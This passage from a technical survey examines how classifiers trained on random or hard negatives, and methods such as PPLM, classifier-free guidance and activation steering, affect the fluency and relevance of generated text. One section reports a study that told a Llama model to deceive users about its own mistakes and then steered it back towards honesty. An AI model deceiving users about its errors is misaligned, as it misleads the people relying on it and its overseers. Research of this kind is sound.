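Without steering, the generator writes the fluent question 40 times as often as the garbled one. At w = 1 the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, and at about w = 1.15 the two questions are equally likely. At w = 2 the generator writes the garbled question about 16 times as often as the fluent one. The classifier's score is still correct, because the garbled question is 50 times as probable in this conversation as in the forum at large, and a relevance score ought to reflect that.

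The example favours the garbled question more than the general steering formula would, because it uses the density ratio where the formula uses the classifier's probability. The probability levels off near 1, while the ratio keeps growing. With probabilities of 67 per cent for the fluent question and 98 per cent for the garbled one, the fluent question stays ahead until w reaches about 9.6. The damage from a perfect relevance score therefore depends on whether the steering method follows the probability or the logit. PPLM is closer to following the logit because of how it normalises its steps.

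### False negatives

Suppose that a share ε of the negative pairs are false negatives, and that these are distributed like the true pairs. Let R be the ratio the classifier would learn if all the negatives were really bad. With the false negatives included, it learns

R / (1 − ε + εR)

This ratio cannot exceed 1/ε, however large R is. With ε = 0.1, a question with an R of 100 gets a ratio of only 9.2, and its logit falls from 4.6 to 2.2. A question with an R of 1,000 gets 9.9, barely more, while one with an R of 2 hardly changes, going from 2 to 1.8. False negatives thus mainly affect the best questions, which end up with nearly equal scores. The questions keep their order, but someone who wants the generator to prefer the question with an R of 1,000 to the one with 100 must steer harder, which also magnifies any errors in the classifier's estimates.

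The 26 clusters of Ubuntu conversations give a rough idea of the effect's size. Suppose, unrealistically, that the clusters were equally large and that each question suited every conversation in its own cluster equally well and no others. One random pair in 26 would be a false negative, and no question could have a density ratio above 26, or a logit above 3.3, however well it fitted the conversation.

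Ma and colleagues introduce a similar overlap on purpose. In their two-answer example, the scores of A, the teacher's preferred answer, and B differ by 2.77 when all the negatives come from the current student. They then replace half of the negatives with answers from earlier versions of the student, which gave A half of the time. More of the negatives now resemble the positives, and the difference falls to 2.01. The ranking of the two answers stays the same, and the reward depends less on what the student currently writes.

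Random pairing produces more false negatives for generic questions than for specific ones. The negative label is usually wrong for an all-purpose question such as "Which version are you running?" but usually right for a question about a rare graphics card. The classifier will therefore tend to rank the specific question above the generic one, even where a person would prefer the generic one. This is the penalty −log p(q) again, since people ask a question more often when it suits many conversations.

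The positive labels contain errors too, because a useless question still got the label 1 when it was paired with its own conversation. If a share δ of the positives are useless questions, the ratio for a completely useless question cannot fall below about δ. Errors in both the positive and negative labels therefore narrow the range of scores.

### What a linear layer can learn from random pairs

The discussion so far has assumed that the classifier can represent any function. Majumder and colleagues describe a classifier that averages word embeddings and applies a single linear layer, which cannot represent the density ratio of random pairs. The argument that follows is not in their paper, and it relies on their short description of the classifier, which may not match their code in every detail.

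A hypothetical forum has only two topics, printers and wireless networks, which come up equally often. The topic of a conversation is coded as c = +1 or −1, and the topic of a question as q = +1 or −1. In true pairs the topics agree, so half of these pairs are (+1, +1) and half are (−1, −1). In random pairs all four combinations are equally common, so checking whether the topics agree would identify half of the random pairs. But a linear score has the form a · c + b · q + d, so any weights that raise the score of one kind of true pair lower the score of the other kind by the same amount. The average score is therefore d for both true and random pairs.

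*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from a model's internal representations, proves this in general. If the loss is convex and the average input is the same in every class, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best one that ignores its input. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) restates the theorem using the logistic loss, which is convex, as the example. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If the classes have the same average input, a linear classifier gives them the same average score. Its expected loss is therefore at least as high as that of a classifier that gives every input this score. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best constant logit is 0. Setting the weight vector v and the constant b to zero therefore minimises the expected loss, at log 2 or about 0.69,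 and gives every pair a probability of 50 per cent.

Random pairing puts the same conversations and questions into new combinations, so the average inputs don't change. If the classifier received only the question, which is one reading of the paper, it would have nothing to learn from.

A classifier that uses products of inputs could do better. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem to polynomials, showing that one of degree N cannot beat a constant if the averages of all products of up to N inputs are the same in every class. When the negatives are random pairs, these averages already differ for products of two inputs. In the forum with two topics, c · q averages 1 for true pairs and 0 for random ones. A classifier can therefore learn relevance if it multiplies features of the conversation by features of the question, but not if it only adds them, even if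 it first transforms each part in a complicated way.

The argument assumes that the mismatched questions come from the same pool as the true ones. If they came from other parts of the forum, the average question could differ between the labels, and the classifier could learn that difference. The argument also assumes that the embeddings are fixed vectors that do not depend on the surrounding words. If the classifier averages over the conversation and the question joined together, the result is exact only when their lengths don't vary. Otherwise, the question's weight in the average depends on the conversation's length, and the class averages can differ slightly. A linear layer could learn that difference, but it would be a poor guide to whether the question fits.

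With a finite sample, training returns a nonzero vector because the averages of 2,500 true and 2,500 random pairs differ by chance, and the linear layer fits that difference. BART-base, which supplied the embeddings, represents each token by 768 numbers. By a standard approximation, a linear classifier with 768 weights, fully fitted to 5,000 examples with meaningless labels, gets about two thirds of those examples right but does no better than chance on new pairs. Training accuracy could therefore have looked respectable even if the classifier had learned nothing useful. Majumder and colleagues report no accuracy on unseen pairs for this classifier. The F1-score they give, 80.6 per cent, is for the separate classifier they used in weighted decoding.

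### How PPLM treats a weak signal

One might hope that a classifier that has learned little would also steer little. PPLM's normalisation prevents this. A step of α · g/‖g‖^γ has the length

α · ‖g‖^(1−γ)

| Length of the gradient | Step at γ = 0 | Step at γ = 1 | Step at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | α | α |
| 0.01 | 0.01α | α | 10α |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001α | α | 100α |

At γ = 0, the gradient is not normalised, so a weak gradient produces a small step. At γ = 1, the setting Dathathri and colleagues used for their classifiers, the strength of the gradient does not affect the step length. Above 1, weaker gradients produce longer steps. In a modified copy of Uber AI's *run_pplm.py* (2018), the script for running PPLM, the default is 1.5, but the example command for a classifier sets it to 1. Anyone who used a new classifier with the default would take the longest steps where the classifier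 gave the least guidance. Majumder and colleagues write that they used the official PPLM code, but they do not report γ.

When PPLM steers with a word list, the size of its steps depends on the strength of the signal. The script divides the gradient by the largest one seen so far in the passage, so the steps shrink at points where a word from the list is unlikely to fit. When PPLM steers with a classifier, the script instead divides the gradient at each layer of the network by its current length.

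PPLM also comes close to following the logit because it normalises the gradient. The gradient of log σ(z) is (1 − σ(z)) times the gradient of z. Once the classifier gives a text a probability of 98 per cent, the first factor is 0.02, which would normally almost stop the steering. Dividing by the length of the gradient cancels that factor. At γ = 1, the classifier's contribution has the same direction and length as if PPLM were climbing the logit. For a classifier trained on random pairs, this means climbing the log density ratio, without the weakening at high probabilities that would otherwise protect the fluent question in the worked example.

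PPLM's penalty on KL divergence offers some protection against a noisy classifier. The script adds the penalty to the classifier's loss before it normalises the gradient, so when the classifier's gradient is weak, the penalty's gradient can make up most of the sum and pull the generator back towards its original output. But the penalty has no gradient until the modified output distribution differs from the original. The first step therefore follows the classifier alone, at full length, even if the classifier has learned only noise.

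### Comparing the two explanations with the ratings

Steering with the Ubuntu classifier made questions more relevant but less fluent. A classifier that had learned a good relevance score should raise relevance and could also reduce fluency. A noisy classifier would explain the loss of fluency but not the rise in relevance from 0.81 to 0.91. That rise is about two and a half times its standard error, by the same rough calculation as for fluency, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings are therefore evidence that the classifier learned a good relevance score, although its description suggests that it was noisy.

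There are at least two ways to reconcile them. The classifiers in PPLM normally take the language model's internal states as input, not its fixed word embeddings. Each state already combines information from many words, so its average can differ between true and random pairs, and a linear layer can then learn something about relevance. If the team's code did this with both the conversation and the question as input, the equal-averages argument would not apply. Or the classifier may have been mostly noise, and relevance rose because the questions became longer. A longer question mentions more things, so raters may have been more likely to see some connection with the conversation. This can't be checked from the study.

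The two accounts also differ on why the negatives cause problems. On the first, random pairing trains the classifier to learn a score that undervalues ordinary sentences, and a more powerful classifier could make matters worse by learning that score more accurately. On the second, random pairing happens to produce data from which a linear layer can learn nothing, and a more powerful classifier would help. Human labels partly avoid both problems. They don't penalise questions merely for being common, and useful questions can differ from useless ones in their average word embedding, which a linear layer can detect.

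Two small experiments would help decide between the accounts. One is to measure the Ubuntu classifier's accuracy on new pairs, which should be close to 50 per cent if it learned only noise. The other is to replace the classifier's weight vector with a random one of the same length and steer BART again. If fluency fell just as far and relevance rose just as much, the training labels would have contributed little to either change.

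## Experiments on steering strength and fluency

Steering can make text less fluent even when people labeled the classifier's training data. The paper that introduced PPLM contains clear evidence of this, two years before the study of clarification questions. Like that paper, most later experiments keep the labels fixed and vary the steering strength or how a method applies the score. They can show how much fluency a generator loses when the classifier is trained without sampled negatives, but not whether sampled negatives would increase the loss.

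### A fluency loss with human labels

Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards very positive or very negative text with a classifier trained on human-labelled film reviews. They tested the generator with neither gradient steering nor ranking, with each alone, and with both. Ranking is PPLM's final step, which selects among several finished passages. Annotators judged whether each passage had the intended sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

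| Variant | Correct sentiment | Rated fluency | Perplexity | Dist-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 | 0.37 |
| Ranking only | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 | 0.37 |
| Gradient steering only | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 | 0.33 |
| Gradient steering and ranking | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 | 0.36 |

Gradient steering alone lowered fluency by 0.75, or about 4.5 standard errors, assuming 90 passages per variant as the paper's description implies. Adding ranking restored most of the lost fluency and nearly doubled the accuracy. Fluency remained 0.25 below that of the unsteered generator, but this gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

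Ranking alone and gradient steering alone used the same classifier with the same labels. They produced the right sentiment about equally often, but their fluency differed by 0.86, so the way a method applies a score can matter a great deal. Ranking alone does not change how the text is generated.

Ranking only works if the generator sometimes produces the desired text by itself. In the topic experiments, ranking raised the share of passages on the right topic from 11.1 to 15.8 per cent, while gradient steering raised it to 46.9 per cent. The steering target was the total probability of the words on a hand-made list, which involves no training examples, but fluency still fell from 3.60 to 3.39, or about 3.4 standard errors with 420 passages per variant. When ranking was added to steering, fluency was 3.52.

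In the sentiment experiment, perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8, despite the large loss of fluency. Repetition is a likely reason, since Dist-1 fell. Ranking includes a filter against repetition, which may explain why it restored fluency, but the experiment did not test the filter separately. Perplexity can also make fluency look worse than it is. A version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positive sentiment had a perplexity of 217, yet annotators rated its fluency at 3.31, about the same as PPLM with ranking.

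### Why fluency collapses at high strength

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, describe a failure they call "Attribute Collapse". Fluency holds up until the steering strength w passes a critical value, then drops rapidly. They attribute this to an imbalance between words that express the attribute and words that don't.

In one example, the classifier scores candidates for the word after "The painting" when the target is positive sentiment. It compares a language model tuned on positive text with one tuned on negative text. The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and the negative model gives it 0.01, so the score for "good" is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. For "of", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, so the score is 0.375. The classifier favors "good" even though "The painting good" is a poor start to a sentence, because the score depends only on how the two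 models differ and both were trained on grammatical text. Human sentiment labels don't change this, because people write both praise and complaints in grammatical sentences.

Suppose that, without steering, GPT-2 gives "of" a probability 100 times that of "good" at this point. At w = 1, steering reduces the ratio to 41. The two words become equally likely at w = 5.2, and at w = 8 "good" is 12 times as likely as "of". The classifier's influence grows exponentially with w, which explains why fluency can seem unaffected over a wide range of w and then collapse.

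As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues replace each probability p from the two tuned models with −1/ln p before computing the score. This lowers the score of "good" to 0.67 and raises that of "of" to 0.46. At w = 8, "of" would then still be about five times as likely as "good". For these two words, the change has the same effect as dividing w by 2.4, but it affects rare words more strongly. If a word has a probability of 0.1 in positive text and 0.001 in negative text, the ratio shrinks from 100 to 3. If the probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.0000001, it shrinks from 100 to 1.4. The method therefore gives only a small boost to the rare but distinctive words that a density ratio favours most.

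Zhong and colleagues also compared several systems on sentiment control, all but one built on the same medium-sized GPT-2. A separate classifier measured accuracy, and three annotators rated the fluency of 100 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. One of the systems, DExperts, steers with two fine-tuned models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert".

| System | Accuracy | Perplexity | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
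| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

PPLM's text was more fluent than GeDi's or DExperts' but matched the target much less often. Since the table gives one setting per system, PPLM may have steered more weakly. A fair comparison would measure fluency at strengths that made the systems equally accurate. Air-Decoding had the highest accuracy and the highest fluency, so strong control need not produce disfluent text.

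### When people and classifiers disagree

The accuracy figures in such comparisons come from classifiers, which may not agree with people about steered text. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, a separate sentiment classifier rated 77.8 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-2's passages as positive, but annotators who compared them with PPLM's passages judged that only 13.3 per cent had the right sentiment.

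*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a similar discrepancy for toxicity. The best detoxified models already had very low automatic toxicity scores, and the paper leaves open whether lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic to human readers or only worsen the side effects. The models had also picked up the toxicity classifier's biases.

Classifiers and people can still agree after an intervention. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) changed a model's parameters to make its answers safer. For Qwen2-7B in English, the number of unsafe answers fell from 84 to 7 according to a safety classifier and from 88 to 3 according to two annotators, so the classifier understated the improvement. It agreed with the annotators on at least 95 per cent of answers in every setting. But the researchers chose this model for the check because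 its text had degenerated least, and agreement might be lower on more damaged text.

A classifier's reliability also depends on the dataset. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) tested seven systems that rewrite sentences to change their sentiment or style. On Yelp reviews, the classifier ranked the systems almost exactly as human raters did, with a correlation of 0.99. On Amazon reviews, the correlation was −0.04. The classifier gave one system a score of 74 per cent on Amazon, but only 7 per cent of that system's sentences satisfied raters on sentiment, content and grammar together. Another system scored 48 per cent, and 29 per cent of its sentences satisfied raters on all three.

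The paper traces the failure to products that attract mostly praise or mostly complaints. The classifier had learned to associate the product with the sentiment, so it misjudged a negative sentence about a popular kind of product. Both datasets had the same kind of labels, positive or negative, and the classifiers had the same design. A difference between datasets can therefore make a proxy fail even when the labels arose in the same way. Such a difference could also explain the contrast between Amazon and Ubuntu in the 2021 study.

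### Guidance without a classifier

Some methods steer without a trained classifier, which removes the question of labels altogether. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied one of them in a masked diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a text in which every position is blank and fills in the blanks over many steps, in no fixed order. The researchers steered it with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model once with the prompt and once without it, then combines the logits for each token:

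(1 + w) · logit with the prompt − w · logit without it

Classifier-free guidance has the same form as steering with a perfect density ratio learned from random pairs, (1 + w) · log p(q|c) − w · log p(q), with the prompt in place of the conversation. It therefore applies, token by token, roughly the score that an ideal classifier would learn from sampled negatives. Zhou and colleagues did not study sampled negatives, but their results indicate how such a score affects fluency in the absence of classifier error.

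In the experiments, LLaDA-Instruct was prompted to write short texts that met a requirement, such as a given sentiment, a given length or the use of ten keywords. The perplexity of the texts was computed with GPT-2.

| Guidance weight w | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: perplexity | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 132 |
| Sentiment: success rate | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
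| Length: perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 1,364 |
| Length: success rate | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Ten keywords: perplexity | 40 | 32 | 37 | 51 | 128 |
| Ten keywords: success rate | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Weak guidance lowered perplexity on all seven tasks where the researchers measured it at different weights, and the minimum was always at w = 0.5. At w = 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. For sentiment and length, w = 0.5 gave both the lowest perplexity and the highest success rate, so there was no trade-off. The keyword task had a trade-off between w = 0.5 and w = 2, where success and perplexity rose together. Above w = 2, success fell while perplexity kept rising.

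As measured by perplexity, a relevance score of this kind evidently need not harm fluency unless the steering is strong. This weakens the idea that random pairing damages fluency by teaching a classifier relevance too well. For fluency to suffer on Ubuntu, the steering would also have had to be strong, or the classifier poor. The curve also shows how a difference in steering strength alone could have produced the contrast in the 2021 study. Even if Amazon and Ubuntu had similar curves, Amazon could lie near the bottom of its curve and Ubuntu far up the right-hand side.

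Guidance has most of its effect early in a text. Zhou and colleagues looked for the point in each text after which they could switch it off without much loss of success. On most tasks, the median was between a sixth and two fifths of the way through. Switching guidance off at that point lowered perplexity on 11 of the 12 tasks where they could measure it, for example from 55 to 35 for sentiment. Averaged over all prompts, including those that needed guidance to the end, success fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task. Steering only the beginning had also helped earlier, in PPLM's topic experiments and in the 2015 chatbot work that penalised only the first few words of a response.

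### Steering with a fixed vector

Activation steering adds a vector v to a language model's internal state while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

PPLM computes a new gradient for every token, but activation steering normally uses the same vector throughout. This vector is often the difference in means, which is the average internal state for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it.

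*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used this method to give an eight-billion-parameter Llama model 50 different behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of famous scientists. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, which included fluency, compared with about 88 for two models prompted with a description of the behaviour. For relevance to the question, steered answers averaged 44.0, and the prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4. These averages cover all trials, including those at the highest strengths, where coherence approached zero, so a well-chosen strength would have done less damage.

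As the steering strength α increased, the behaviour's score rose to a peak at a low or moderate α and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. How well steering worked also depended on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model, 90.8 to 87.9. For public figures, it scored 51.4 to prompting's 89.1, perhaps because adding a vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply facts about the life of someone such as Marie Curie.

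Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used for each vector. Vectors from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed, which they attribute to lower noise. This is one of the few results here on training data. They didn't vary the source of the labels, but the result fits the idea that a noisy classifier on Ubuntu disturbed the generator more.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered which kind of question a model asked about a topic, a task closer to that of the 2021 study. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. A judge model classified each question into one of seven kinds and scored its fluency and form from 0 to 5.

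When average fluency was kept at 4.5 or above, steering made the Llama model ask about consequences 97 per cent of the time, but about causes only 44 per cent of the time. Stronger steering raised the figure for causes to about 70 per cent but reduced fluency. Morise suggests that the model rarely asks about causes by itself, so steering has to push it further from its normal output. On Gemma 2 9B, however, steering produced questions about causes at least 95 per cent of the time with fluency scores above 4.9, so how much fluency was lost for the same kind of question depended heavily on the generator. In the 2021 study, the two BART models had learned from very different text, and useful questions may have been further from what the Ubuntu model normally wrote.

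### Where and when to apply the push

Two papers from 2026 reduce the damage by making the intervention more selective. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, first looked for the point at which coherence breaks. It collapsed sooner when they pushed a model towards an extreme persona than towards neutral answers. The collapse barely showed in standard tests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within half a per cent for all personas but one, even where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity was not clearly related to coherence.

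Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to the usual practice of adding the vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. This total combines the persona with grammar, facts and everything else the model represents, so adding the vector also amplifies unrelated noise. They instead steered just three attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, in the layer where the persona first appeared.

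The comparison used the average trait score attainable while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in a Qwen model, this score was 60.7 when steering the three attention heads and 17.8 with the usual intervention in the residual stream. Steering the heads gave the best result of five intervention sites in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama involved harmful traits, such as making things up. If spreading the intervention widely damages fluency, PPLM is likely to be affected, because it changes the stored keys and values across many layers.

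Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, choose which tokens to steer. They train a logistic regression classifier on the model's internal states to separate honest from dishonest answers, and use its weights as the steering direction. One of their methods moves a token by 2α(m − ρ) if its position ρ along that direction falls short of the decision boundary m. At α = 1, the token ends up as far beyond the boundary as it was short of it. Tokens nearer the boundary move less, and those already on the honest side stay where they are, whereas PPLM with γ = 1 never shortens its steps.

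The researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive users about its own mistakes, then steered it back towards honesty. Selective and uniform steering achieved similar honesty and coherence in single answers, though the researchers had chosen settings that kept at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. However, uniform steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and produced the most repetition in long conversations. When the target was compassion, answers under uniform steering also became less coherent over ten turns, while those under the selective methods stayed coherent.

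### Classifier directions and steering directions

A classifier can separate two groups of texts well and still give a bad direction for steering a generator, because its weights encode how to tell the groups apart rather than how the groups differ.

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers. The first rises with both usefulness and sentence length, and the second rises only with length. The best linear classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels out length and leaves usefulness. But a useful and a useless question of the same length differ only in the first number, so the pattern that usefulness produces is (1, 0). A generator that follows the classifier's gradient raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount. The drop in the second number is what a shorter sentence would produce, and it has nothing to do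 with usefulness.

More generally, if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ and with means μ₊ and μ₋, the best weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The difference in means is the pattern. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ boosts directions in which the internal state normally varies little, because a small difference is easier to detect there. This helps classification but makes steering risky, since a large push in such a direction takes the generator into states it never reaches when writing normally. Good human labels don't remove this risk, because the formula describes even the best possible classifier.

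There is little experimental evidence for this explanation. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in Gemma models, but that prompting steered best of the methods they tested, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did badly at both tasks, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in response that they can outperform simple baselines. Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the two groups of examples lay and how well the resulting vector steered. These results show that good detection does not guarantee good steering, but neither *AxBench* nor Bas and Novak's study isolates the difference between weights and pattern. Herbster and colleagues compared the two directly and found that the logistic regression direction lay close to the difference in means in every layer,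 so the distinction can hardly have mattered there.

Using the pattern instead of the weights might not have helped on Ubuntu. If the classifier there averaged fixed word embeddings, the difference in means between true and mismatched pairs would also have been sampling noise.

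## Experiments that change the negatives

Some studies change the negatives while keeping the kind of text the same. This comes closer to testing the 2021 suspicion than the experiments on steering strength, which mostly left the classifier's training data unchanged. Negatives can vary in difficulty (how hard they are to tell from the positives), in how often their "bad" label is correct, and in how closely they resemble the generator's current output. Most of the studies change more than one of these properties at once. Few measure fluency, and many never use the classifier to steer a generator.

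### Good questions labelled bad

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* describes a model that ranks clarification questions about posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each post, a search engine retrieved the ten most similar posts, including the post itself, and one clarification question asked about each. The post's own question got the label 1 and the other nine got 0. These negatives come from discussions of similar problems, which makes them harder than random ones but also means that many would have been worth asking about the original post. The paper acknowledges this and calls the labelling scheme noisy.

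Technical experts later checked the ten questions for each of 500 posts, with two experts per post. For about 60 per cent of the posts, both experts accepted more than two of the nine negatives. We can estimate the overall share of false negatives from the paper's results for random ordering, which puts a question that both experts accepted in first place 26.4 per cent of the time. This means that both experts accepted an average of 2.64 of the ten questions per post. They both accepted the post's own question for 76 per cent of the posts, so the other 1.88 accepted questions were negatives. About 21 per cent of the negatives were therefore false.

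Despite these errors, the model's top-ranked question was one that both experts accepted for 36.1 per cent of the posts, compared with 26.4 per cent by chance. But the model only ranked questions that people had written, so the study did not measure fluency.

### Optimising a score learned from random pairs

Rao (2018), in *Teaching Machines to Ask Useful Clarification Questions*, moved from ranking questions to generating them, an approach also presented in Rao and Daumé (2019). She used what she called a utility model as the steering target. Its positive examples were real triples of a context, a question and its answer, and its negatives combined a context with a random question and that question's answer. In the 2021 study, which Rao co-wrote, Majumder and colleagues used the same method on Ubuntu, except for the answers.

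Rao applied it to Stack Exchange posts and to Amazon home and kitchen products. The Amazon experiment therefore resembles an experiment that the 2021 study did not run, which would have used a classifier trained on random pairs to steer the generation of shopping questions.

Her generator was a recurrent network, an older design than BART. It wrote a question, a second network wrote a hypothetical answer, and the utility model scored the result. Training then raised

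(r(q) − r(b)) · Σ log p(qₜ | the context and the words before qₜ)

where r(q) is the score of the generated question q, and r(b) is the score of the question b that the generator writes when it always picks the most probable word. A question that beats this baseline becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less so. The reward did not govern the whole question. At first the generator learned every word by imitating human questions. With each pass through the data, the reward took over two more words at the end, but it never reached the first two.

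Rao tested one version with a fixed utility model and another in which the model kept learning. She suspected that a model trained only on human-written questions would give a weak signal about generated ones, so in the second version the utility model became a discriminator that learned to tell human questions from the generator's latest output. Both kinds of question came with generated answers. If the human questions had kept their real answers, the discriminator could have told the two kinds apart by the answers alone.

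Five crowd workers judged each question that the systems wrote for 300 Amazon products.

| | Grammatical (0–1) | Relevant (0–1) | Useful (0–1) | Specific (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No utility model | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 3.05 |
| Fixed utility model, random pairs | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| Utility model updated on generated questions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 3.52 |
| Questions people asked | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 3.38 |

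Optimising a score learned from random pairs left grammaticality unchanged. By the same rough calculation as for the 2021 ratings, the true change is probably within 0.03 of zero, much smaller than the 0.12 fall on Ubuntu. The fixed utility model did not make questions more useful, but it seems to have made them more specific. A score that approximates pointwise mutual information should increase specificity, because it favours questions that are rare elsewhere. Usefulness rose only when the utility model was trained on the generator's own questions.

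This is the best available evidence against the idea that sampled negatives harm fluency wherever a system optimises against them, but it is not conclusive because the studies differed in other ways. Rao's utility model was a deep network that could combine features of the context and the question, so it could learn relevance where a single linear layer could not. It also influenced generation through training rather than through PPLM's gradient steps. Finally, Rao's raters found 99 per cent of the human questions grammatical, compared with 83 per cent in the 2021 study. Either the home and kitchen questions were cleaner or the raters were more lenient, and lenient raters would miss a mild loss of fluency.

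Rao found that both versions sometimes joined two unrelated sentences or repeated the last word, faults that don't show up in the averages. One question about mopping cloths ended with the word "mop" seven times in a row. She attributes the repetition to the recurrent network's difficulty with long-range dependencies. The reward may also have contributed, since it applied only to the later words, where ungrammatical stretches also tended to appear in the 2015 chatbot work.

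For Stack Exchange, Rao collected no human ratings because crowd workers lacked the technical knowledge. She judged from reading the output that the fixed utility model produced longer but less grammatical questions than the updated one. One example is "do you have a swap partition partition?" Steering with a model trained on random pairs therefore did no measurable harm to grammar on Amazon but apparently did some on Stack Exchange. The 2021 study found the same contrast between shopping and technical text, but here the labels came from random pairs for both, which suggests that the type of text matters. The evidence is thin because Rao gives no counts and does not say how grammatical the Stack Exchange questions were without a utility model.

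### Harder negatives for scoring dialogue

Research on chatbots has varied the negatives more systematically. The classifiers in this work judge whether a reply suits a conversation, and the usual negative is a reply taken at random from another conversation. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues suspected that such negatives are too easy. For *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), they had annotators write adversarial negatives for more than 11,000 everyday conversations. These reuse words or ideas from the conversation but make no sense as replies. For a conversation about push-ups, one annotator wrote "Push up the window and look out for a minute."

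They then trained several classifiers on different negatives and measured how often each told good replies from bad. Guessing would be right half the time. DEB is a version of the language model BERT with extra training on Reddit conversations, and RUBER-Large is a recurrent network.

| Classifier | Negatives in training | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
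| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |

Classifiers trained on random negatives rely heavily on how much a reply has in common with the conversation. This lets them reject replies from other conversations, but it misleads them when a bad reply shares words with the conversation. Training only on adversarial negatives creates the opposite weakness, and RUBER-Large then does much worse on random ones. Sai and colleagues raised DEB's accuracy in recognising adversarial negatives from 45.6 to 70.9 per cent by adding just 1 per cent of the adversarial negatives to its random ones.

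A generator steered by this kind of score could raise it by repeating words from the conversation, whether or not the result made sense. This could explain why the steered Ubuntu questions became more relevant and less fluent. But Majumder and colleagues did not measure how many words the questions shared with the conversations.

Writing adversarial negatives by hand is expensive, so later studies automated it. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) tried two methods in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*. Mask-and-fill blanks out parts of a suitable reply, and a language model fills the gaps as if the reply belonged to a different conversation. The keyword method writes a reply to a random conversation using keywords from the real one, or words related to them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 two examples of human-written negatives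 in *PNEG* and asked for five irrelevant replies containing keywords from the conversation. This cost about three cents per conversation, roughly a tenth of what human writers cost.

Both teams used Sai and colleagues' dataset of conversations. The table shows both teams' results for BERT as percentages. Gupta and colleagues report how often BERT classified a reply correctly, and Lee and colleagues report how often it ranked the one good reply above five bad ones.

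| Negatives used in training | Gupta and colleagues: adversarial test | Gupta and colleagues: random test | Lee and colleagues: adversarial test | Lee and colleagues: random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 77.8 | 89.3 | 67.4 | 86.5 |
| Random and retrieved by word overlap | 84.4 | 87.7 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Random and mask-and-fill | 87.5 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Random and keyword method | 87.0 | 89.3 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
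| Random and GPT-3 | – | – | 93.7 | 86.7 |
| Random and human-written | 91.2 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 87.0 |

Every kind of hard negative helped a lot on the adversarial test and changed little on the random one. GPT-3's lead over the other automatic methods is probably somewhat inflated, because its prompts contained human-written negatives of the same kind as those in the test. Lee and colleagues list worse performance on random tests as a limitation of their method. Random-test performance fell with one of three language models on these conversations, and again on a second dataset, where the score dropped from 81.5 to 77.4 per cent.

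These comparisons did not measure fluency, and no generator was optimising against the classifiers. They show that classifiers trained on random negatives learn a shortcut, but not how the text changes when a generator exploits it.

### Scrambled replies

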